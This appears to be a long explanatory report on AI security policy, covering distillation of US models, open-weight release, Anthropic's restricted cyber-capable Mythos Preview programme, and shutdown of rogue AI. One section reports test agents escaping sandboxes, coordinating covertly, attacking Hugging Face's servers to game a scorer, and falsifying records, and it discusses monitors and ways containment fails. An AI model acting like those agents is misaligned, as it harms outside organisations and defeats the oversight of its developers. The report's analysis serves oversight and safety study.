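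The agencies say that these companies have extracted billions of tokens in millions of interactions since at least late 2024. MeriTalk lists the targets as versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies also said that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered them.

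Some of the evidence comes from the American developers. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed about 13 million to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek, so the accused companies may differ greatly in how much they copied. Anthropic's threat report of 10 September again named Moonshot and DeepSeek, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily check these figures because only the developers can see who sent which questions. The developers also compete with the companies they accuse.

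#### How much distillation explains

Distillation seems to play a smaller part in the Chinese companies' strategy than the joint warning claims. The warning, as quoted by CyberScoop, calls it the core of that strategy and "not merely a supplement". But DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and ten billion tokens of answers from American models would be less than a thousandth of that. The accused companies still had to collect most of their data and train large models themselves.

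A small amount of good material can have a large effect late in training, when a model that already knows a lot learns to reason and use tools. DeepSeek showed this openly with its own models in 2025, when it used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, to make much smaller models considerably better at mathematics and programming. Millions of exchanges with a frontier model could therefore be very valuable. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes about half the gap in capability. Chinese companies need their own chips and engineers to close the other half.

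Distillation can pass on a model's abilities without its safeguards, because a model trained only on useful answers does not automatically learn to refuse what the original would refuse. All six of the accused companies have published open-weight models, so an ability copied from a closed American model may end up on the computers of people with no connection to China.

#### Countermeasures and China's reply

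Developers can look for unusual patterns of questions, check who their customers are, close accounts and hide the model's detailed reasoning. They cannot rule out copying entirely, because copiers can use the same answers that developers sell. Stricter checks also exclude some honest customers, and hidden reasoning makes it harder for researchers to find out why a model made a mistake. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that direct copying may be fairly simple to stop, but that conversations third parties have collected and sold are a harder problem.

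The White House memo promised to share information with the companies and help them coordinate their defences. Lawfare, an American publication on security law, welcomed the quick response but was "underwhelmed" by the measures. The State Department also told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. These steps do not stop a company outside American jurisdiction from training on answers it already has.

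The Chinese embassy in Washington denied the spring accusations and said Beijing attached great importance to protecting intellectual property, TechRadar reports. In September, China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. It is also unclear whether distillation is legally theft. The developers' terms of service forbid it, but American copyright law generally does not protect text that a machine wrote without human authorship. The developers also trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission.

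### Releasing the weights

Access to a model can range from use inside one company, through paid access over the internet, to publication of the weights, code and data. Publishing the weights is the one step a developer cannot reverse. While hosting a model, the developer can limit each customer's use, investigate abuse, improve the safeguards and switch the model off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer can do none of this to a downloaded copy.

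A company that finds a serious fault in a hosted model can correct it for everyone the same day. The publisher of an open-weight model can only offer a corrected version, and the people the correction is meant to stop are the least likely to install it. Removing safeguards is also common. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models modified specifically to disable their safeguards.

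Licences do little against people who intend to break them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) report in *Beyond the Binary* that Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models even though its terms prohibited military use. Websites that host open-weight models can remove dangerous ones, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that the original restrictions often disappear when somebody uploads a modified version.

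#### How far open-weight models lag

In 2024 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were five to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. In 2026 it put the gap at about four months. That figure can be lower than the seven-month average lag for Chinese models because it also counts American models, such as Meta's, which were the best open-weight models for part of the period. Britain's AI Security Institute puts the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

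Given these figures, caution by any single developer offers limited protection. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January, its developer can block requests to use it and guard the weights well. But by summer, somebody may be able to download a model with a similar ability and no working safeguards.

The danger from open-weight models depends on who can run them, as well as on how far they lag in capability. The largest ones need expensive servers, which a lone criminal may not own, although anyone can rent them. Small models that run on a laptop are less capable, but they are improving too. The price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

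#### The case for openness

Researchers can study an open-weight model far more thoroughly than one they can only question over the internet. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) explains that access to the weights lets people outside the large companies test a model with stronger attacks and examine how it works inside. The experiment that cut short DeepSeek R1's reasoning to study its political refusals depended on this access, as did Perplexity's uncensored version of the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that outsiders may find and repair flaws sooner, but only if enough of them have the skill and somebody acts on what they report.

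Open release can also help defenders. A hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to a foreign company can run an open model on its own machines, and a small security team can adapt one to search its software for flaws. Without open models, these users would depend on a few suppliers that can raise prices or end their access.

Poorer countries depend most on openly released models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count in which only 39 countries had public cloud data centres, and 30 of those offered the processors needed for AI. A government without such processors cannot train an advanced model, but it can download a small one and adapt it to a local language. It is still not an equal partner, because the developer decides what to train and when to stop publishing, and usually keeps the training data to itself.

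Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that open Chinese models may attract companies that find American ones too expensive. If the United States stopped its developers from publishing weights, many of these companies would probably choose Chinese models instead of paying for closed American ones.

#### Does restriction push people out of sight?

Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models may reduce what regulators can see more than it reduces the risk. People who lose legal access would turn to informal copies, to foreign cloud services or to suppliers outside Western rules. His objection is to restriction without a supervised alternative, and he compares three policies:

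- If governments restrict access and offer nothing in its place, use moves to unmonitored places.
- If they also provide subsidised access on monitored computers, most ordinary users stay where somebody can check for abuse, and mainly those who want to avoid supervision leave.
- If they allow open weights but build controls into the chips, models can spread widely while the hardware records or limits how people use them.

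Gomes favours the third policy. It would use chips with a tamper-proof unit that can prove facts about a computation, such as the size of a training run, without revealing the model. He proposes starting with signed records of large training runs, regular check-ins by the chips, and a rule that ties the most capable models to registered installations. This rule would stop people from copying frontier models freely, so it is itself a restriction. Gomes acknowledges that chips already in use have no such unit and would keep working for years.

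His evidence that restriction leads people to hide what they do is indirect. He cites chip smuggling after the American export controls, including a network that moved at least $160 million worth of processors. This shows that some buyers evade a ban, but it concerns chips rather than models, and the controls still reduced what China could buy. He also cites a survey of 302 security managers, 69% of whom knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Those tools were public chatbots, so the companies that ran them could still monitor use that was hidden from the employer.

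The argument works best for models that people have already downloaded. A ban would make honest users stop reporting what they do with them, while criminals kept their copies. The argument is less convincing for a new, unpublished frontier model, because people who want it must wait until somebody steals it or a competitor publishes something similar. With a lag of about four months, that wait may be short, but some people would give up or fail in the meantime.

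Gomes's stronger objection is that a rule covering only published weights would miss a similar problem with closed models. Some companies let customers train a closed model on their own examples, and researchers have shown that this can also weaken its safeguards. The company can at least check what customers do and withdraw the service, which the publisher of an open-weight model cannot.

#### Publishing some models and withholding others

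Several proposals would make publication depend on how dangerous a model is. Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish weights only after credible tests show that they can keep the risks acceptable. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would use the lower two of its three tiers to preserve the benefits of open weights, and would withhold the weights of the most capable systems. Universities could still study and modify most models, and customers could use the most capable ones under supervision.

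The dividing line would have to depend on tested abilities, because better algorithms keep producing smaller models that can do what only large ones did before. These models can fall below a threshold like the one in European law, which presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The line should also move when defences improve. A model that finds a certain kind of software flaw may become safe to publish once most organisations have repaired that flaw.

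Testing before publication matters more for open weights than for a hosted model, because published weights cannot be recalled. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that British and American government bodies have recognised withholding weights as one of the strongest safeguards available, but that there is no clear procedure for deciding when to do so. Özcan and colleagues add that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

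Voluntary tiers therefore have the same weakness as voluntary security. If ten companies could each publish the same dangerous model, and each was 80% likely to withhold it, the chance that all ten would withhold it is about 11% (0.8^10). These numbers are also invented, and real companies watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. But the company that publishes will tend to be the one that thinks the danger is smallest, and everyone else has to live with the consequences. A national law could bind developers in one country, but many of the strongest open-weight models currently come from China. Without the Chinese government's cooperation, an American or European rule would mostly change whose models people download.

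## The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

A few months' lead over other developers is most useful if people spend it repairing whatever the new model could attack. Anthropic tried this in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at breaking into computers. It declined to sell the model to the public and offered it to about 50 organisations so that they could fix their software first. This plan is the best case for relying on protective measures alone because it needs no treaty or ban on research, but it does need defenders to work faster than the capability spreads.

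### What the model could do

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that someone could misuse, and an exploit is a working method of doing so. Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had been present for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, where automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the fault. The programmers who maintain the software had fixed both before the announcement.

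Anthropic chose these examples itself, so an outside test is better evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network in which a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the attack in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

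The simulated network was an easy target because nobody was defending it, the model started with access to it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. The results suggest that Mythos Preview could take over a small, neglected office network, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

Ten attempts are also too few for a precise comparison. A model with a 45% success rate would succeed in three or fewer of ten attempts about a quarter of the time, and in six or more about as often. The difference between GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos Preview could therefore be luck, though other tests point the same way. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, most of them on developing exploits, and found the released version of Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend and GPT-5.5 two to three months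 ahead.

Epoch AI is less sure that the model was a great advance in finding vulnerabilities. Serious published flaws at 21 large organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic was paying for far more searching than before. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview at first found only one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data. Its clearest advantage for defenders was raising fewer false alarms, which saved people time.

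### Who got access

The first partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports free software that much of the internet runs on. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that help secure open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026) notes that most of the early partners were American companies.

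Anthropic later loosened the terms. Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026) reports that from 18 May partners could share their findings with others who might have the same weaknesses. On 2 June Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements first. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access too. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the company declined to name the new members, so outsiders cannot judge the selection.

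*Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research*, a page on the news aggregator Feedbagel, links to an article whose headline says that unauthorised users had accessed the model. The headline alone does not establish how many people were involved or what they did. Unauthorised use would be less serious than theft of the weights, because Anthropic could still close the accounts. But the company has to rely on the security of all 200 organisations with access.

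On 9 June Anthropic announced a public model of the same class, Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passes risky questions about computer security and biology to an older model. Mythos 5, the version with fewer restrictions, remained limited to approved users. A week earlier, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) had said that, as far as the company knew, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Anthropic therefore kept the whole class of models from the public for about nine weeks, after which safety also depended on the filters.

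### How many flaws people repaired

Companies that own their code could act quickly. *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report of 22 May, says that the first partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in about a month. Using Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

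Repairs to open-source software were much slower, because volunteers maintain a lot of it. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself. Outside security firms reproduced most of the findings they received and judged the severity of each. Somebody then had to write a report, design a repair and test it. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had repaired 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they were already dealing with a flood of poor bug reports written by AI.

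The backlog grew over the summer. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 possible vulnerabilities by 2 November. It had reported 5,087 of them to 680 projects, and maintainers had repaired 629, or about one in eight. At the average pace since April, repairing the other 4,458 would take about four years. The pace may improve, since some of the reports were recent, but new reports keep arriving.

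Some vulnerability reports do not warrant a fix, and Anthropic had sent 3,225 reports directly to maintainers without an outside check. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity points out that curl's maintainers had decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, had accepted six as minor, and had not yet decided on the other nine.

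Garrity counts only 217 repairs, the number marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) publicized this lower figure more widely. It is probably too low, because Garrity also found 442 officially numbered vulnerabilities that he could credit to Anthropic, more than twice as many as the ledger lists as fixed. But even the dashboard's figure of 629 is small compared with the number of findings.

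Attackers had used only two of those 442 vulnerabilities, which Garrity takes as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it has an interest in how people judge a rival source. The low number could also mean that the programme worked, since a flaw is less useful to criminals if somebody fixes it before publication. The count also excludes attacks that nobody has noticed.

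The partners' results are larger but harder to check. They found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that these figures come from only 33 organisations and that more than 9,300 patches (software repairs) have been released so far. That is about one patch for every 14 vulnerabilities, including those Anthropic found, but the share repaired may be higher because one patch can fix several flaws.

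### How much time the restriction gained

Estimates of the time gained depend on what counts as catching up. GPT-5.5 matched the April result on AISI's network test within two months, but on Epoch AI's broader measure it was still four or five months behind the version of Mythos Preview that partners had. Customers could buy GPT-5.5, but OpenAI reserved a version with fewer restrictions for vetted defenders, so the matching test result did not mean that every criminal had access to an equally capable tool. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months.

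An open-weight equivalent would matter more, because nobody can vet its users. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that lag holds, one would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, though it may take longer because Mythos Preview is so far ahead of trend.

Organisations also take time to install a patch once it exists. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* measured this delay for flaws that attackers were already using. Organisations needed about 55 days to fix half of them, and a fifth were still open after 180 days and 8% after a year. Anthropic says maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview finds. The timeline combines these figures for a flaw that a maintainer heard about on the day of the announcement.

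| Date | Repair of one flaw | Spread of the capability |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2026 | The maintainer receives the report | About 50 organisations have access |
| 21 April | The patch is ready | |
| By the end of May | | GPT-5.5 matches the first AISI result |
| 15 June | Half of the affected systems have the patch | Fable 5 announced six days earlier |
| 7 August to 7 November | Roughly a third of systems are still open at the start, and just under a fifth at the end | Projected open-weight equivalent |
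| 21 April 2027 | 8% of systems are still open | |

*An illustration that applies average times to a single flaw.*

The head start was worth having for this flaw, because without it the maintainer might have begun work only when attackers had the same tool. But most flaws were not fixed this fast. The two-week average calculated in May probably covers only completed repairs, not the slow ones still unfinished. In November, by which time open-weight models were projected to have caught up, seven out of eight reported open-source flaws still had no known patch.

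Anthropic has since shortened its deadlines. From January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* will usually give maintainers 30 days, down from 90, to repair a serious flaw before the company tells the public. Anthropic will normally publish full technical details 30 days after a patch. The shorter deadlines put pressure on slow maintainers and warn users sooner. But in Verizon's data, 85% of the flaws were still open 30 days after a patch, so many users will be exposed when the details appear.

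Waiting also has risks, because other people, including criminals, may find the same flaw. The number of findings marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to about 1,650 in November. Some may be flaws that Anthropic's own scans found twice, but Garrity attributes the rise to other people finding and fixing the flaws first.

### Who gains from better tools

The offence-defence balance describes whether a new technology helps attackers or defenders more. Both can use an AI model that finds software flaws, but defenders have to repair the flaws they find, while attackers need only one they can still exploit. Defenders also have an advantage, because they can check their code before releasing it.

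Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that attackers may benefit first and defenders later as both sides invest more. A small calculation shows why. Suppose a program has N flaws, attackers and defenders each find a share f of them independently, and the defenders' repairs reach users for a share s of the flaws they find. The number that attackers can still use is

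E = N × f × (1 − s × f).

| Share of flaws each side finds | Every repair reaches users | 80% do | 12% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 | 80 |

*Usable flaws out of 100. The 12% is roughly the share of reported open-source flaws that maintainers had patched by November.*

If every repair reaches users, improving a tool that both sides share helps attackers at first, then helps defenders as they come to find nearly every flaw. A head start lets defenders avoid the worst of that early stage. If they already find 90% of flaws while attackers find only 10%, attackers can use one flaw in 100. But if fewer than half of the repairs reach users, every improvement in the shared tool leaves attackers with more flaws to use. The formula treats the two sides' discoveries as independent. In practice, they may find many of the same flaws, which helps defenders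 if they repair them and makes delay more harmful if they don't.

Equipment that nobody can update has an s of zero. A router's manufacturer may no longer exist, and a hospital may need the manufacturer's approval to change a scanner's software. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used in billions of devices, that could have let criminals convincingly fake a bank's website. The maintainers fixed the library, but each manufacturer still has to deliver the new version to its devices. The only remedies for old equipment may be to disconnect it, put a protected computer between it and the internet, or replace it. These take much longer than installing a patch, and small clinics and water companies may not be able to afford them.

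Programmers can also rely less on finding each flaw. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes a project in which Anthropic searched 25 open-source programs for code that was unnecessarily exposed to strangers. The maintainers of OpenSSH, which many people use to log in to distant computers, then made about 20% of the code inaccessible to anyone who had not logged in. This protects against undiscovered flaws in that code.

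### Adaptation, buffers and resilience

Jamie Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, give the general theory behind this approach. They expect control over who can develop and use a capability to become harder as more developers acquire it, so they argue that society should also reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread. People can avoid a harmful use (for example, by making it illegal), defend against it, or remedy the damage afterwards. For a hospital facing hackers, that could mean stronger criminal penalties, patched computers, and backups that let doctors keep working after an attack.

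The best objection is that some software projects are much better able to adapt than others. Mozilla could assign paid engineers to hundreds of repairs, while some open-source maintainers had to ask for fewer reports. Money helps to some extent, and in August, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits from Anthropic for open-source security. But credits pay for more use of AI, which can't replace experienced people who know the code and can decide whether a repair is safe.

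In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, argues that governments and companies should use the time before a capability spreads, which she calls the adaptation buffer, to prepare for its spread, because keeping it scarce permanently would require increasingly intrusive control. Glasswing follows this advice closely, although Anthropic also imposed restrictions that Toner would treat as temporary.

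One weakness of Toner's proposal is that nobody knows in advance how long a buffer will last, and buffers can overlap. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Defenders may still be fixing the flaws one model found when the next model finds more. CyberScoop quotes an industry report that says organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who find flaws faster than defenders can patch them. Toner could reply that this is a reason to start earlier, but that reason would apply even without a buffer.

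Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They favour resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, over nonproliferation. They consider nonproliferation hard to enforce, and argue that restricting AI to a few companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They expect AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to adjust, as they did with electricity. Epoch AI's evidence partly supports this view. One security company also claims that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. If so, restricting Mythos Preview did not keep all of its abilities scarce.

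Their argument is less convincing for sudden harm that is hard to reverse. If a patient dies because an attack delayed treatment, the hospital cannot undo the harm the way a bank can refund stolen money. Criminals may also adopt a tool faster than hospitals do, because they do not need to train staff or satisfy regulators. In that case, a temporary restriction can prevent harm while hospitals prepare. Limited release is therefore compatible with resilience for a while, provided that somebody does the repairs.

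### Who chooses the defenders

OpenAI has continued the practice with GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has classed as reaching the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety rules. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI plans to give more defenders access through a programme called Daybreak.

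Developers now decide who gets the best defensive tools, and organisations lobbied Anthropic for months to be included. The developers also sell these tools, so the companies they choose may gain an advantage over competitors. Starting with organisations whose software many others use makes sense, because a repair to Windows or Linux also protects people outside the programme. But a regional hospital also has badly configured systems of its own, which Microsoft cannot fix. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need such tools.

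In October Anthropic replaced the invitations with three levels of access. Security teams, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply for the first. The second is for authorised test attacks and is open only to organisations. The third has the fewest restrictions and is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and flight control. This is fairer than lobbying, but a talented beginner with no record still has difficulty getting access.

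The US government also has a large influence over access. It vets applicants for the third level together with Anthropic, and in June it used export control powers to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the company later restored Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations after the government approved. A foreign water company could therefore lose its defensive tools because of a decision in Washington, while attackers in its region were getting better ones. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run large projects like this. Such a body could publish its criteria and hear appeals, but it would need developers' permission to use their models.

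Limiting which customers can use the model also does not stop it from misbehaving inside the developer's own systems, where its cyber skills are available without the public filters.

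## AI agents that broke out of their tests in 2026

In July 2026 several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers. Nobody had asked them to, and OpenAI thought it had cut them off from the internet.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

#### The test and its barriers

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software, so that it could choose suitable safeguards. In each task, an agent has to use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Many of these were probably impossible, because the test's creators estimate that in 30% to 40% of the programs the specified flaw cannot be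 used to retrieve the flag.

OpenAI switched off the safeguards it uses in its products because they would have hidden the models' full abilities, and relied on isolation instead. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer that was supposed to keep it away from the internet and the other agents. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model. According to its technical report, OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

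#### The attack

The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, sent two employees and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July onward. On the evening of 8 July, one agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could find it. Within hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages on this improvised message board. About 1,200 eventually used it, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. They divided up the work, and a few agents handed out hundreds of assignments to the rest.

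About 700 agents took part in the main attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Early on 12 July many of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

#### What the agents were looking for

The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to calculate the flag for any task. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and they expected the scorer to reject a flag that an agent had not obtained in the intended way. They searched Hugging Face for clues about how to fool this check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have received full marks without the attack by submitting the flags they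 already had.

Transcripts that METR read later suggest that the models knew they were hacking, contrary to what Fortune (2026) reported in late July. In the reasoning they wrote out as they worked, many agents noted that the attack was unethical and outside their task, then joined it because it might help the whole group. Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. One hesitated until another agent told it to go ahead. A few refused, and some tried to stop the others from moving private data. Written reasoning is not a reliable guide to what causes a model's behaviour, but it shows that most of these agents could state the rule they were breaking.

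METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for people to read in six days. They had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading, although it was one of the two models in the attack. They say they can't rule out that it misled them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained records the agents had falsified, and as far as METR could tell, these were all small experiments.

#### Who noticed

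| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet during training |
| 27 June | An alarm leads staff to agents misusing an internal service, but they advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Security staff investigate an outage that the agents caused and repair the system |
| 7 July | Testing resumes |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
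| 16 July | Hugging Face reports an attack by an unknown AI agent |
| 19 July | An alarm alerts OpenAI to agents attacking its own research systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack on Hugging Face |

Hugging Face therefore noticed the breach before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that Hugging Face had already reported it to law enforcement. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI had software that monitors its models' written reasoning but was not running it on these tests. It estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate benefits from hindsight, but such an alert would have come in time to stop the attack.

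#### The response and the pauses

By 23 July OpenAI had shut down nearly all work with the research model's family and locked away the weights. It now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever it trains or tests them with tools. If staff receive one of the most serious alerts and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also training models to stop and report when a task seems impossible, and wants to automate shutdown for severe problems.

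In August the company announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) for two weeks on models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped cybersecurity tests by outside partners and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI's repairs did not end the problem. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September another agent got past limits on internet access during training and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. These pauses are among the few cases in which a developer has delayed work on its most advanced models because its own barriers had failed.

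### Open doors and broken barriers

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to examine its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations without permission. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April, and a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all worked with the same Israeli startup, which may have mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Britain's AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs.

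These incidents are evidence of different problems. If somebody leaves a test connected to the internet, the result shows little about how strong a proper barrier would have been. The remedy is to check the connection before starting. The result is still evidence about the model, which attacked real organisations once it could reach them. The institute's count is also mainly evidence about behaviour, because an agent can break an instruction without breaking through any technical barrier.

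OpenAI had a barrier and had tested it, but the agents got past it by finding software flaws that nobody had known about. This is worrying because fixing those flaws does not rule out others. But the barrier also had weaknesses that OpenAI could have avoided. Thousands of supposedly separate agents shared one internal service, the monitoring was off, and OpenAI resumed testing after staff had seen agents communicate through that service. A better barrier might have held, at least against these models.

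### Why no test can catch every harmful program

Developers cannot always avoid the problem by checking in advance whether a program would do harm. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no checking procedure can give the right answer for every possible program.

Their proof relies on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually finish or run for ever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can answer this. If one existed, somebody could write a program that applied the procedure to itself and then did the opposite of the prediction. The argument about harm has five steps:

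1. Suppose there were a perfect checker, Harm(P, x), that always said correctly whether running program P on input x would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, Q, that first runs T on I in a harmless simulation and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
3. Q does harm if T finishes, and does no harm if T runs for ever.
4. The checker's answer about Q would therefore reveal whether T finishes.
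5. This works for every T and every I, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that impossible, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

The proof rules out less than the paper's title suggests. It also applies to ordinary software, yet engineers still prove important facts about particular programs, especially ones they wrote with a proof in mind. A checker could also reject every program it can't prove safe, which would block all harmful programs but also many harmless ones. People can also choose not to run a program at all.

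The practical obstacles to proving today's AI models harmless are larger than the theoretical one. Nobody has defined "harm" precisely enough for a computer to check, and nobody knows how to prove much about the behaviour of a network with billions of weights. If developers ran only models they could prove harmless, they would have to switch off nearly all their current models.

### Shutting down a system that has escaped

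If a barrier fails and nobody stops the system in time, the last resort is an emergency shutdown. Wasinger and Yang, writing in The Hill in December 2026, propose preparing for this with early warning, shutdown at home and international isolation. Early warning matters most, because in July OpenAI took nine days from the start of the main attack to connect it to its own agents.

The most detailed study of shutdown is by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a paper from Brown University. They describe six steps of increasing severity:

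| Step | Who has to act | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it and cancel its passwords | Developer, cloud company | It has accounts nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's computers |
| Shut down the data centre | Data centre operator | The operator refuses or cannot be reached, or the system has compromised it |
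| Force others to cut the network connections | Network companies | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested |
| Cut the electricity | Power company, government | Backup power takes over, or the system is running abroad |

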